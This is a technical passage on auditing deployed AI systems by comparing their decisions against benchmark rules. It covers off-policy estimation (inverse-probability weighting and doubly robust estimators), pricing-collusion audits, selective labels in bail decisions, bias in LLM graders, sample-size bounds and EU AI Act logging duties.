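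The optimiser fails because small errors in its inputs lead to huge errors in its portfolio. Suppose two almost perfectly correlated assets each have an expected return of 8 percent and the same risk. The best split is half and half. If the investor mistakenly estimates one return at 9 percent, the optimiser puts 635 percent of the money into that asset and bets 535 percent against the other. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that, with 25 assets, the optimiser needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares, but investors typically use five or ten years.

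Optimisation is more likely to beat equal shares when it has a long history of data, few assets and a large true advantage. Later researchers have proposed many ways of reducing the estimation error, and Yuan and Zhou list several in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*. So neither body of work shows that simple rules beat AI systems in general, although some deployed systems have lost to them. Simple rules have the greatest advantage where a system must estimate many quantities from little data, so a loss is harder to excuse in a system that learned from millions of similar cases.

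### How many rules to include

A longer list of benchmark policies catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. The insurance system in the earlier example passed against two constant rules and failed once the list included a cut-off at $10,000. But on 100 fair coin tosses, the best of ten unrelated rules will get about 58 right by luck, and the best of a thousand about 66. A system that guesses will get about 50, so going from ten rules to a thousand doubles its apparent regret from 0.08 to 0.16, even though no rule can predict the tosses better than guessing.

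As with group regret, the guarantees for learning algorithms loosen only slowly as the number of policies grows. In the version Roth gives, going from ten policies to a million raises the limit on regret by a factor of only about 2.4. But a larger class still needs a longer log before a gap is strong evidence. A sensible compromise is to choose a short list and a longer one in advance and report their results separately, because doing worse than one of three policies is stronger evidence than doing worse by the same amount than one of three thousand.

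### An audit of marketing budgets

The marketing audit by Pathak and colleagues shows how these choices affect a result. Small percentages can matter in marketing because budgets can be large. *Learning to Spend* (2026) reports, for example, that Expedia Group increased its marketing spending to about $6.8 billion in 2024.

Pathak and colleagues used past records to estimate a response curve for each budget item in each period. Each curve gives the expected return for any level of spending. They then calculated the best split of the same total budget under several stability limits, the strictest of which is the 20 percent cap described earlier.

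They kept each hindsight plan fixed and simulated its returns, and those of the actual budget, many times. Each simulation added random variation in outcomes and allowed for errors in the curves. This produced a distribution of possible regrets. The share above zero is the probability that the plan would have done better than the actual budget. The table shows how many of the 64 combinations of portfolio and planning horizon reached various probability levels.

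| Largest change per period | At least 60% probable | At least 80% probable | At least 90% probable | Average gain in the 80% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 20% | 8% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 75% | 28% | 9% | 10.3% |
| 40% | 88% | 38% | 9% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 89% | 42% | 12% | 12.8% |
| No limit | 89% | 47% | 22% | 14.0% |

An auditor who accepts 60 percent probability finds a shortfall in most cases under any of these limits. If the auditor requires 90 percent, that share drops to 12 percent or less, except when the plan has no stability limit.

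Pathak and colleagues conclude that moderate changes achieve most of the gain. The curves for larger changes are largely guesses, because the company rarely or never spent such amounts. They add that this uncertainty can make a shortfall harder to establish. That may be true for individual portfolios, but the totals don't show it, since the share of cases never falls as the limit loosens. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) calls regions with so little data "audit blind spots" and proposes filling them with targeted trials.

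The hindsight plan is only partly fair by the conditions above. It has the same total budget and payoff, but it is built using every period's response curve in advance. The stability limit, as written in the paper, also applies only from the second period, so the plan can use any opening split. The plan also moves money to where the curves look highest, and the simulations centre on those same curves. If a curve is too high by luck, the simulations credit the plan with a gain that doesn't exist, as happened with the portfolio optimiser and its 9 percent asset. The reported gains therefore probably overstate what a planner could have achieved. A comparison with "keep last period's split" would show smaller gains, but it would be much harder to excuse the deployed system for losing to that rule.

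### Can an auditor always find a rule that wins?

An operator whose system fails may object that some benchmark will always beat it, and this is true if the class of benchmarks has no limits. If the log contains even one mistake, say in case 412, the rule "do what the system did, except in case 412" does better.

A benchmark chosen after the results are known can look better than it is, even when careful researchers choose it. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They got 44.4 right on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 48 right, and only nine officers beat it. But he mentions the ratio in a footnote and gives no sign that he had picked it beforehand. With so few firms, some of its lead may come from choosing a ratio that happened to fit them well.

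The objection is much weaker when the task itself determines the class of benchmarks. In the pricing audit, the benchmarks are all the prices the seller could have charged, so the regulator doesn't choose among them. For other classes, the auditor can deposit a dated list of rules with a third party before opening the log, and later publish the result for every rule on it. The operator should be able to add rules but not remove them, since an operator who controls the list can fill it with weak ones. If a rule beats the system and the operator attributes this to luck, the auditor and operator can check how the rule does on the next month's cases.

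Even with a dated list, an experienced auditor will know from earlier logs which rules tend to win. But the operator had those logs first and could have adopted one of those rules.

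## Estimating what the benchmark would have achieved

Regret depends partly on the payoffs of actions the system didn't take. Some logs supply these payoffs directly, which is called *full feedback*. For example, the correct folder for a document doesn't depend on where the system put it, and whether it rains doesn't depend on the forecast. Once someone has established the right answers, the auditor applies the benchmark to the recorded facts and counts how often it is right.

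Counting still gives wrong results if the system's own answers determined which cases were checked. A bank that checks only the payments its fraud detector flagged can't score a rule that would have flagged different ones. A log of settled loans also contains too many defaults, because a loan can default in its second month but usually reaches full repayment only in its last. A safer sample is every loan granted before a certain date, counted once all their terms have ended.

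### Weighting outcomes by their rarity

Most deployed systems produce only *partial feedback*, meaning that the log records only the outcome of the chosen action. An insurer can't estimate the missing outcomes by comparing the claims it investigated with those it paid, because it presumably investigated the more suspicious ones.

If the system chose partly at random and the operator recorded the probabilities, an auditor can estimate what the benchmark would have achieved. Suppose the system had a 0.1 chance of choosing action $b$ in each of 1,000 similar cases. It would choose $b$ about 100 times. If 70 of those choices succeeded, each success can count for ten cases, itself and nine in which the system chose another action. The estimated success rate for "always $b$" is then 70 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.7.

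In general, let $\pi_t(b)$ be the action probability, the chance that the system would choose $b$ in case $t$. The estimated payoff of $b$ is

$$\hat{u}_t(b) = \begin{cases} u_t(b) / \pi_t(b) & \text{if } a_t = b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is *inverse-probability weighting*. A success on an action with probability 0.1 counts as 10, and every case in which the system did something else counts as 0. Both numbers are absurd as descriptions of a single case, but their average is right:

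$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{u}_t(b)] = \pi_t(b) \cdot \frac{u_t(b)}{\pi_t(b)} + (1 - \pi_t(b)) \cdot 0 = u_t(b).$$

The probabilities and the benchmark's choice of action may both vary from case to case. For each case, the auditor uses the probability that the system gave to the benchmark's action. This probability must be above zero, and it must be the actual chance that the system would take that action, which is different from a classifier's confidence. If a classifier is 60 percent confident in its first choice but always acts on it, the probability of that action is 1, and the log contains no information about the alternatives.

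The estimate is right on average but noisy. With a true success rate of 0.7 and an action probability of 0.1, the standard error over 1,000 cases is about 0.08. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 0.26, which is too large for most purposes. The noise also adds to the advantage that the benchmark chosen as best in hindsight already gets from luck, because the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average.

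### Adding a model of the outcomes

An auditor could instead fit a model that predicts the payoff of each action from the facts of the case. Such predictions vary less, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the prediction and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct it. If $m(x_t, b)$ is the model's prediction, the estimate is

$$\hat{u}^{\text{DR}}_t(b) = m(x_t, b) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_t = b]}{\pi_t(b)} \big( u_t(a_t) - m(x_t, b) \big),$$

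where $\mathbf{1}[a_t = b]$ is 1 if the system chose $b$ and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.65 for $b$ in every case, while the true rate is 0.70. The correction adds 0.05 on average, so the estimate is still unbiased. Its standard error over the same 1,000 cases is about 0.046 instead of 0.08, because the weights now multiply the model's errors rather than the whole payoffs.

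The estimator is called doubly robust because it also helps when the recorded probabilities are wrong. Suppose the operator recorded a probability of 0.1 but the system really chose $b$ with probability 0.2. Plain weighting then counts every success twice as heavily as it should and gives a success rate of 1.4 instead of 0.7. The doubly robust estimate is 0.65 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.75, and with a perfect model it would have been exactly right. So the estimator is unbiased if either the probabilities or the model is correct. It can still be biased if both are wrong, and if the system never took an action, there is no data to correct the model's prediction for that action.

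### The pricing audit as a procedure

Hartline and colleagues designed an audit that uses plain weighting. For each round, the log must contain the probability of every price the seller might have posted, the price it did post and the resulting sales. The regulator does not need the rivals' prices or any facts about the buyers. The method assumes that the seller drew each price from the stated probabilities, and Hartline and colleagues think sellers could demonstrate this with cryptography.

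The regulator first estimates the sales that each price would have produced. Suppose in one round the seller had a 70 percent chance of posting 0.60 and a 20 percent chance of posting 0.50, and it posted 0.50 and made a sale. Estimated sales are then 1/0.2 = 5 at 0.50 and zero at every other price. With a cost of 0.1 per unit, this round counts 0.7 × 0.40 × 5 = 1.4 in favor of the rule "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.50 instead". A round in which the seller posts 0.60 and makes a sale counts 0.50 against it. Averaging these amounts over all rounds gives the estimated gain from that replacement. Adding up the gains from the best replacement for each price gives the estimated swap regret.

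The regulator may know only a range for the seller's cost, so it repeats the calculation for the costs in that range and keeps the lowest result.

Next comes a margin of error. With $k$ prices, a highest price of $\bar{p}$ and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, it is

$$\delta = \frac{k \bar{p}}{T} \sqrt{2 \log\frac{2k^2}{\alpha} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \frac{1}{\min_p \pi_t(p)} + 1 \right)^{2}}.$$

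The probability of the least likely price in each round determines the margin, so halving the smallest probabilities nearly doubles it. A longer log reduces the margin, but only with the square root of the number of rounds.

The seller passes when estimated regret plus the margin is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target level of regret. Given a long enough log with enough exploration, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ will very probably pass. A seller whose regret is at least $2r$ under every plausible cost will very probably fail. Sellers in between have no assurance of either result.

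Adding the margin puts the burden of proof on the seller, because a system fails if its log contains too little information. That may suit a regulator who can require sellers to keep good records, but failing for lack of information isn't evidence of avoidable losses. To show that a system did worse than a benchmark, an auditor should subtract a margin from the estimate and check whether the result still exceeds the regret threshold. If the threshold lies between the estimate minus the margin and the estimate plus the margin, the log is inconclusive.

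### What exploration costs

Many systems always take the action they rate highest, so their logs contain no randomness. Hartline and colleagues show how to add enough to give each of $k$ actions a probability of at least $\underline{\pi}$. The operator picks an action uniformly at random with probability $k\underline{\pi}$ and otherwise lets the system decide as usual. For example, giving each of 10 actions a probability of at least 1 percent requires making 10 percent of decisions at random.

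The guaranteed limit on regret rises by the same $k\underline{\pi}$, here 0.1, measured as a share of the highest possible payoff. The modified system also needs about 11 percent more rounds for its original algorithm to make as many decisions as before. The guarantee requires that the algorithm perform about as well when it is not used in a random selection of rounds, which the authors prove for algorithms whose regret vanishes over time.

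The 0.1 is an upper bound, and the actual loss depends on how bad a random action is. In the earlier example, the first seller has a cost of 0.1 and a rival that charges 0.66. If it can choose among ten prices from 0.1 to 1.0, the best price earns about 0.177 per buyer and a random one earns about 0.102 on average. Exploring in a tenth of rounds therefore reduces its earnings by about 0.0075 per buyer.

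That is well below the ceiling but more than the 0.006 the seller would pass up by colluding at 0.60. Among sellers that explore, an honest one has a regret of about 0.0075 and a colluding one has about 0.0127. A cut-off of 0.010 would separate them, provided the log is long enough to make the remaining error much smaller than the difference between their regrets.

An auditor with a short list of benchmarks needs less random exploration, because the deployed system only has to have some chance of taking the actions that those benchmarks would take. If the only question is whether "always pay" would have beaten an insurer's system, the operator can pay a small random share of the claims it would otherwise investigate. Some systems shouldn't explore freely. A system that chooses drug doses, for example, should randomize only among options that doctors already regard as equally reasonable.

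### Actions the system never tried

In the 2024 audit, the margin becomes infinite if the seller gives even one price a probability of zero, so the seller can't pass. This is harsh on a shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement that every price have a positive probability with a worst-case assumption. They estimate sales as before for prices the seller sometimes posts, and assume the highest sales compatible with the log for the rest.

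The log gives an upper limit on sales at an untried price only because demand doesn't rise with price. Those sales can't exceed sales at the nearest lower price that the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the audit assumes that everyone would have bought.

For example, a seller with a cost of 0.1 might always charge 0.50, sell to 40 percent of buyers and earn 0.16 per buyer. At 0.60, it would have earned at most 0.20, if the same 40 percent had still bought. At 0.40, it would have earned at most 0.30, if everybody had bought. If these are the only three prices, worst-case regret is 0.14, and true regret could be anything from zero to that amount.

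A short proof in the 2025 paper shows that a better estimator can't close this gap. Two markets can differ only in how many people would buy at the highest price, which the seller never posts. Suppose nobody would buy at that price in the first market, while in the second as many would buy as at the next price down. The two markets produce identical logs, so any fixed calculation gives the same answer for both. But if 45 percent would buy at 0.40 in both markets, the seller above has a true regret of zero in the first and 0.04 in the second. A single estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 0.02 in one of them, no matter how many rounds are logged.

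So an auditor who must not pass a high-regret seller has to assume the highest regret consistent with the data. Hartline and colleagues also prove that no audit meeting this requirement can be more lenient than theirs. Such an audit can fail a seller like the one in the first market, who has done nothing wrong but can't show it without trying the higher price.

Outside pricing, the worst case is often too pessimistic to be useful, because no rule like "demand falls as price rises" limits what an untried action could have achieved. Suppose a support system never offers refunds and satisfies 70 percent of customers. Refunds might have satisfied everyone, so its worst-case regret against "always refund" is 0.3, even if that would be a foolish policy. An auditor trying to prove a loss has to assume the opposite, that refunds would have satisfied nobody, and so cannot prove any loss from the log.

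The 2025 paper also covers sellers that never recorded their probabilities. If the true probabilities change very slowly, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appeared within a window of time. Even with ten prices, a million rounds and probabilities that move by at most one in a million per round, the guaranteed error at 95 percent confidence is about 0.04, which is four times the probability of an action that the system takes 1 percent of the time. The method also doesn't transfer easily to systems that respond to the facts of each case. For example, an insurer that investigates the largest 30 percent of claims doesn't give every claim a 30 percent chance of investigation.

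### Refused loans and jailed defendants

The one-sided feedback that a lender gets also occurs in hiring, bail and medical testing, where only one of the two possible decisions reveals the outcome. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. The missing outcomes can be estimated from accepted applicants with the same recorded facts, but only if the decision-maker saw nothing relevant outside the records. If a lender refused some applicants because of a worrying letter from an employer, for example, the accepted applicants are safer than the refused ones who look identical in the data.

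Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this in a study of bail decisions in New York City. Some judges are more lenient than others, but cases are assigned largely by chance, so the judges see comparable defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct is on record, and remove the 10 that an algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They can then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80 to see which selection was better, without guessing what the jailed defendants would have done.

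The comparison works in only one direction because the algorithm can jail people the lenient judge released but can't release people she jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues' broader simulations suggest that an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) uses the same variation between judges to estimate ranges for the missing outcomes. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them commit an offence. We don't know how many of the 10 jailed defendants would have offended, so between 18 and 28 of the 100 would offend if all were released. Suppose a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 comparable defendants, and 10 of them offend. Then between 8 and 18 of the 30 she jailed would have offended, or 27 to 60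 percent.

If 65 percent of the people she released from some other group went on to offend, she released people who were riskier than those she jailed. No belief about the missing outcomes can justify that, unless she had a reason other than risk to treat the groups differently. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the New York judges made systematic mistakes of this kind.

Both methods need several decision-makers with different standards and near-random assignment of cases. A single AI system with one cut-off provides neither. An operator can create the variation by randomly assigning cases to versions with different cut-offs, or by granting a small random share of the loans the system would refuse. Losses on loans that go bad are then part of the cost of the audit.

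### Scoring free text

Weighting is useless for a chatbot because the benchmark's exact reply will almost never appear in the log. The auditor can instead run the benchmark alongside the system. Both receive the same messages, only the system's reply goes to the customer, and a grader scores both replies. This produces the benchmark's reply but doesn't show whether the customer would have accepted it or what she would have written next.

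When there are thousands of replies to grade, the grader is usually another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) found that a strong model agreed with human preferences in over 80 percent of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and possibly the grader's own writing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the agreement rate is out of date, but a new grader still needs to be checked for agreement with human preferences and for these biases.

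A grading error that favours the system can reverse a comparison, while one that affects both sides equally does little harm. Suppose the benchmark is right 75 percent of the time and the system 70 percent, so regret is 0.05. The grader accepts 95 percent of right answers from either, but it accepts 30 percent of the system's wrong answers, which are long and confidently worded, and only 10 percent of the benchmark's. The system then appears to win, scoring 75.5 percent to the benchmark's 73.8 percent.

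A modest number of human labels can correct bias in the model's grades. The auditor has the model grade every case and people grade a random sample, then adds the average difference in the sample (human minus model) to the model's average over all cases. Angelopoulos, Bates, Fannjiang and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the grader as the outcome model and the human labels supplying the correction.

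In the example, the model's grades give a regret of −0.0175, and the human labels add 0.0675 on average, which restores the true value of 0.05. If the model grades 10,000 cases, people check 400 of them, and the errors on the two sides are unrelated, the standard error is about 0.022. With the 400 human labels alone, it would be 0.032. Adding the model's flawed grades therefore improves precision about as much as doubling the human sample would, but only because people checked some of them. If those people also favor long answers, as the model does, the correction will leave that bias in place.

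### Probes where the log is thin

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (October 2026) explains how to choose targeted trials, or *probes*, for systems whose actions affect what happens next. Coverage is especially difficult for these systems because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If a benchmark is twice as likely as the system to take each of 20 recorded steps, the sequence gets a weight of about a million.

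The paper therefore weights individual situations by how often each policy reaches them. Its measure of poor coverage is

$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)},$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the policy under evaluation spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $q(s,a)$ is the corresponding share in the data. The lowest possible value is 1, when the shares match.

If the policy divides its time equally between two situations and 95 percent of the log comes from the first, Ψ is about 5.3. If the auditor runs the policy itself until half the data are new, Ψ falls to about 1.25. Sending every new trial to the second situation instead lowers it to about 1.00. In practice the auditor can't start a probe at any arbitrary point, since a car has to drive to a junction before it can turn there. The method accounts for this limit and updates the plan as results come in,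 usually in three rounds.

The researchers tried it first in a small simulated maze, where the policy's true value was about 3.0. With 100 logged runs and no probes, the typical error was also about 3.0. Doubly robust estimation had a typical error of 3.4 on the same logs. Five random probes barely helped. Running the policy itself five times reduced the error to 0.86, and five designed probes reduced it to 0.29. With 200 probes, the last two approaches were almost equally accurate.

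In a driving simulator built on real traffic recordings, estimates from 1,000 logged scenarios had a typical error of 0.038. Fifty designed probes reduced the error to 0.011, compared with 0.023 from running the driving policy fifty times. The advantage disappeared with 200 probes, and in one setting with only 500 logged scenarios, running the policy did slightly better. Designed probes are therefore worth the effort mainly when trials are scarce.

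To measure regret, an auditor would have to treat the benchmark as the policy under evaluation. The method handles one policy at a time, so an auditor with a large class of benchmarks would need to compromise between their different gaps. Probes also have to be safe to run. The driving tests took place in a simulator, and their results apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

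### What stored records can't settle

The proof about untried prices has a more general counterpart in *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026), also from October 2026. The paper considers an auditor who must decide from stored evidence whether an update to an AI agent is safe to deploy. Suppose a new rule for granting access passes every offline check. The rule might stay safe after deployment, or different people might start to use a sensitive route and the rule might harm a small group of them. If the stored evidence is the same in both cases, the auditor must make the same decision in both.

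They derive a lower bound on the auditor's error rate. Suppose the auditor approves the update with probability $p$, blocks it with probability $q$ and declines to decide with probability $r$, so that $p + q = 1 - r$. Because the evidence is identical in both futures, these probabilities are too. The auditor is wrong with probability $p$ in the harmful future and $q$ in the safe one, so the larger of the two error rates is at least $(1 - r)/2$, even if the auditor randomises the decision. An auditor who declines to decide in 20 percent of cases will therefore be wrong at least 40 percent of the time in one of the futures.

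Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments with identical records but opposite outcomes. Each of nine decision rules gave the same answer for both deployments in every pair. The pairs were built to guarantee this, so the result confirms that no hidden information leaked but doesn't show how common such pairs are in practice.

The more informative part uses fresh data. A monitor tracked new outcomes for each group of users and approved the update only once every group's harm rate was clearly below a limit. After 20,000 observations, it met the researchers' standard of correctness for all 272 safe and all 272 harmful deployments. A harder test varied the size of the harm, the size of the affected group and the share of missing outcomes. Only four of the 18 combinations gave reliable answers within 20,000 observations.

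A group that makes up 2 percent of users contributes only 400 of the 20,000 observations. With two groups and a 5 percent error rate, the monitor's formula gives a margin of about 14 percentage points for the smaller group, which is wider than the differences it had to detect, all 10 points or less. The monitor's estimates also depend on harm rates staying stable and on outcomes going missing by chance. If people who suffer harm stop reporting, collecting more data won't correct the estimate.

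A hindsight audit limited to past cases doesn't need to predict who will use the system next. It can estimate what a benchmark would have achieved on those cases if the system explored enough and recorded the probabilities of its actions.

### What operators must record

The EU's AI Act contains the most relevant logging duties, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Suppliers must also collect and analyse performance data after release, and these organisations must monitor the systems' operation.

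These duties don't yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on July 27 postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

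The Act sets out detailed minimum contents only for the logs of certain remote biometric identification systems. For other high-risk systems, it describes what the logs should make possible, such as spotting risks and monitoring performance. It doesn't require logs to include action probabilities, and the estimators above are of little use without them. The six-month minimum retention period is also too short for many outcomes, since most borrowers will still be repaying their loans when it ends. An operator who wants an auditable system has to record the probabilities voluntarily at the time of each decision and keep them until the outcome is known.

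## How many decisions an audit needs

A log with perfect records can still be too short to audit. An audit may need a few thousand decisions or several billion, depending on the size of the shortfall, the number of benchmarks, how often the system tried the actions the benchmarks recommend, and how conservative the auditor's formula is.

Even with full feedback, a benchmark that did better than the deployed system on the logged cases may have done so by chance. With partial feedback, the benchmark's result on those cases is also uncertain, because it has to be estimated.

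### One benchmark, named in advance

Suppose the auditor chooses one rule before opening the log and wants to detect whether it is 2 percentage points more accurate than the system. Each case scores 1 if only the rule was right, −1 if only the system was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. If exactly one of them is right in 20 percent of cases, a 2-point lead means that only the rule is right in 11 percent of cases and only the system is right in 9 percent. The variance of these scores, $\sigma^2$, is about 0.2.

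The average of $n$ scores has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the auditor treats a lead as real only if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a true lead $\Delta$ to clear that bar in 80 percent of logs, it has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. (Statisticians call this 80 percent power.) Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, \sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{6.18 \times 0.2}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}100.$$

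Halving the lead quadruples the number of decisions needed, so detecting a 1-point lead would take about 12,400. Cases where the rule and the system do equally well add no noise, so if they differed in only 5 percent of cases, about 770 decisions would be enough to detect the 2-point lead. This is a good reason to compare them on the same cases. If the auditor instead measured the system's accuracy on one set of cases and the rule's on another, and the true figures were 80 and 82 percent, each set would need about 4,800 cases.

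### The best of a thousand benchmarks

Picking the best rule after seeing the results can invalidate the audit just described. Over 3,100 cases, chance typically shifts a rule's measured lead over the system by about 0.8 points. If the auditor tries 1,000 unrelated rules, none better than the system, the best will appear to lead by about 2.6 points on average, which is more than the real lead the audit was designed to find.

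The simplest protection is a margin so wide that none of the 1,000 estimates is likely to be off by that much. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, applies to independent scores between −1 and 1. It says that the chance of the average exceeding its true value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of $m$ rules is at most $m$ times as large, which statisticians call a union bound. Setting the total equal to the accepted error rate $\alpha$ gives

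$$n = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{m}{\alpha}.$$

For 1,000 rules, a margin of 5 points and an error rate of 5 percent, the audit needs about 7,900 decisions. The auditor can then treat any rule that leads by more than 5 points as truly better than the system, no matter how she picked it. The number of decisions needed grows slowly as rules are added, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. The same formula gives 2,400 decisions for one rule and 13,400 for a million.

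Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here because it covers the possibility that every decision scores 1 or −1, whereas four-fifths of these scores are zero. A normal approximation using the actual variance gives the same margin with about 1,200 decisions.

Another remedy is to split the log, choose the best-scoring rule on the first part and test only that rule on the second. Because the rule is fixed before the test, 3,100 decisions in the second part are again enough to detect a 2-point lead. But the first part has to be long enough to find the right rule. If one rule is really 2 points ahead of the system and the other 999 are level with it, the auditor will pick the right one only about a quarter of the time from 3,100 decisions, and nearly nine times in ten from 10,000.

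In 2000, the economist Halbert White proposed a method called the *reality check*, which uses the whole log for both purposes. It draws many new logs at random from the cases in the real one. For each new log, it records the largest increase in any rule's lead compared with the real log. These increases show how large a lead luck can give the best rule on the list. If the real winner's lead is larger than 95 percent of them, luck is an unlikely explanation.

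White's reality check accounts for how similar the rules are, because it tests them all on the same redrawn cases. A thousand cut-offs between $10,000 and $11,000 are practically one rule, so the check requires little more evidence for them than for one. The union bound corrects for a thousand separate chances of a lucky result, however similar the rules are.

The reality check calculates how large a lead luck could produce as if every rule on the list were exactly as good as the system. An operator could exploit this by adding bad rules with erratic results, which would increase the lead a good rule needs to pass the test. Letting the operator add rules to the list, which seemed harmless earlier, would therefore be risky. Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability largely fixes this by dividing each lead by its standard error and discounting rules that did far worse than the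 system.

### Actions the system rarely took

If the system took the benchmark's action 1 percent of the time, inverse-probability weighting counts a payoff of 1 as 100, and the variance can be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100, compared with 0.2 in the full-feedback example. To detect a gap of 0.05 with one benchmark, again with 80 percent power, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times 100}{0.05^2} \approx 250{,}000.$$

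With full feedback, about 500 decisions would have been enough. The system takes the benchmark's action in only about 2,500 of the 250,000 decisions, and the rest contain no information about what that action would have earned.

The figure of 250,000 decisions assumes that the benchmark always recommends the rare action and that the action nearly always succeeds. If the benchmark agrees with the system's usual choice in 80 percent of cases, about 50,000 decisions are enough. If the action succeeds 70 percent of the time and the auditor has a good model of the outcomes, the doubly robust estimator needs about 52,000. More exploration also helps. If the system takes the rare action with a probability of 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the audit needs 25,000 decisions instead of 250,000.

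### The pricing audit's theorem

The pricing audit has to examine every possible swap between prices, and Hartline and colleagues proved how many rounds are enough for it. With $k$ prices, a highest price of $\bar{p}$, a minimum action probability of $\underline{\pi}$ and a target regret of $\varepsilon$, their theorem requires

$$T = 2 \ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha} \left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}} + 1\right)^2.$$

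For ten prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 1 percent, a target of 0.05 and an error rate of 5 percent, that is about 6.8 billion rounds. A seller who set a new price every second would need 215 years. Even this is too few to guarantee that a seller exactly at the target will very probably pass. The proof of that guarantee needs a margin of half the target, so the appendix version of the paper's theorem requires four times as many rounds, or about 27 billion.

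The theorem gives a number of decisions that is certainly enough but may be far more than necessary. The 6.8 billion is about 27,000 times the figure for one benchmark with the same action probability and gap, and the excess has three sources.

| Difference from the one-benchmark calculation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Uses the largest possible error in a round instead of the variance | 102 |
| Gives each of the ten prices a tenth of the permitted error | 100 |
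| Covers every pair of prices, with a guaranteed bound instead of a normal approximation | 2.7 |

The factor of 102 comes from Azuma's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but allows each round to depend on earlier ones. It allows for an error of 101 in every round, although errors of about that size occur only when the seller posts a rare price. A related inequality that uses the variance would reduce the total to about 66 million rounds. The factor of 100 arises because the proof allows for large errors in the same direction at all ten prices at once. Only the smallest factor comes from what the audit adds, which is checking all the swaps with a firm guarantee.

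Hartline and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that the bound is large. They suggest that the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions, and they leave finding a better bound as an open question. In their simulation, two sellers chose among 19 prices for a million rounds, and one seller's estimated regret was between 0.003 and 0.012, depending on the cost the auditor assumed. The researchers compared these estimates directly with an example threshold of 0.006. If the sellers spread their 1 percent of exploration evenly over the prices, the formal margin of error would have been about 150, although regret in this market cannot exceed 1.

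This would matter in a real audit because the pass rule includes the margin. Under the published formula, every seller in that simulation would fail, however well it set its prices.

### Cases that resemble one another

The formulas for one benchmark and for a thousand assume independent cases. Real cases often come in groups, such as several claims from one customer or a week of claims after the same storm. If each group has $g$ cases whose scores have correlation $\rho$, the auditor needs $1 + (g - 1)\rho$ times as many decisions. With ten cases per customer and a correlation of only 0.1, the auditor needs 5,900 decisions instead of 3,100. For the same reason, an auditor who uses White's method should redraw whole customers or whole weeks instead of single cases.

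Economists have dealt with dependence mainly by making simplifying assumptions about it. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, review the two best-known tests for comparing forecasts. Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test assumes that the statistical pattern of the outcomes stays the same over time. Giacomini and White's 2006 test allows the pattern to change but requires the influence of past events to fade. An auditor can rarely verify either assumption from the log.

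The pricing audit avoids the problem because it covers only the logged rounds. Its errors come from the seller's random price choices, and the log records their probabilities, so demand can follow any pattern. But an operator who wants to know whether the benchmark would do better next month still has to assume that next month will resemble the past.

### Who bears the doubt

Suppose an audit estimates a regret of 0.03 with a margin of error of 0.04, and the regret threshold is 0.05. The true regret could plausibly be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.07. Because this range includes the threshold, an auditor can't prove fault (regret above 0.05) and an operator can't prove compliance (regret below 0.05), so the outcome goes against whichever of them has the burden of proof.

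A log four times as long would halve the margin. If the estimate stayed at 0.03, the upper end of the range would then be 0.05, just low enough for the operator. The auditor's position wouldn't improve, and it shouldn't if the true regret is 0.03.

The burden of proof also affects what operators record. An operator benefits from exploring little and deleting logs early if the auditor must prove fault, but has a strong incentive to keep good records if it must prove compliance itself. The pricing audit already places the burden on the operator, and *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes the same for AI deployments in general. Under that proposal, a deployment is certified only if the highest failure rate compatible with the audit results is below the limit.

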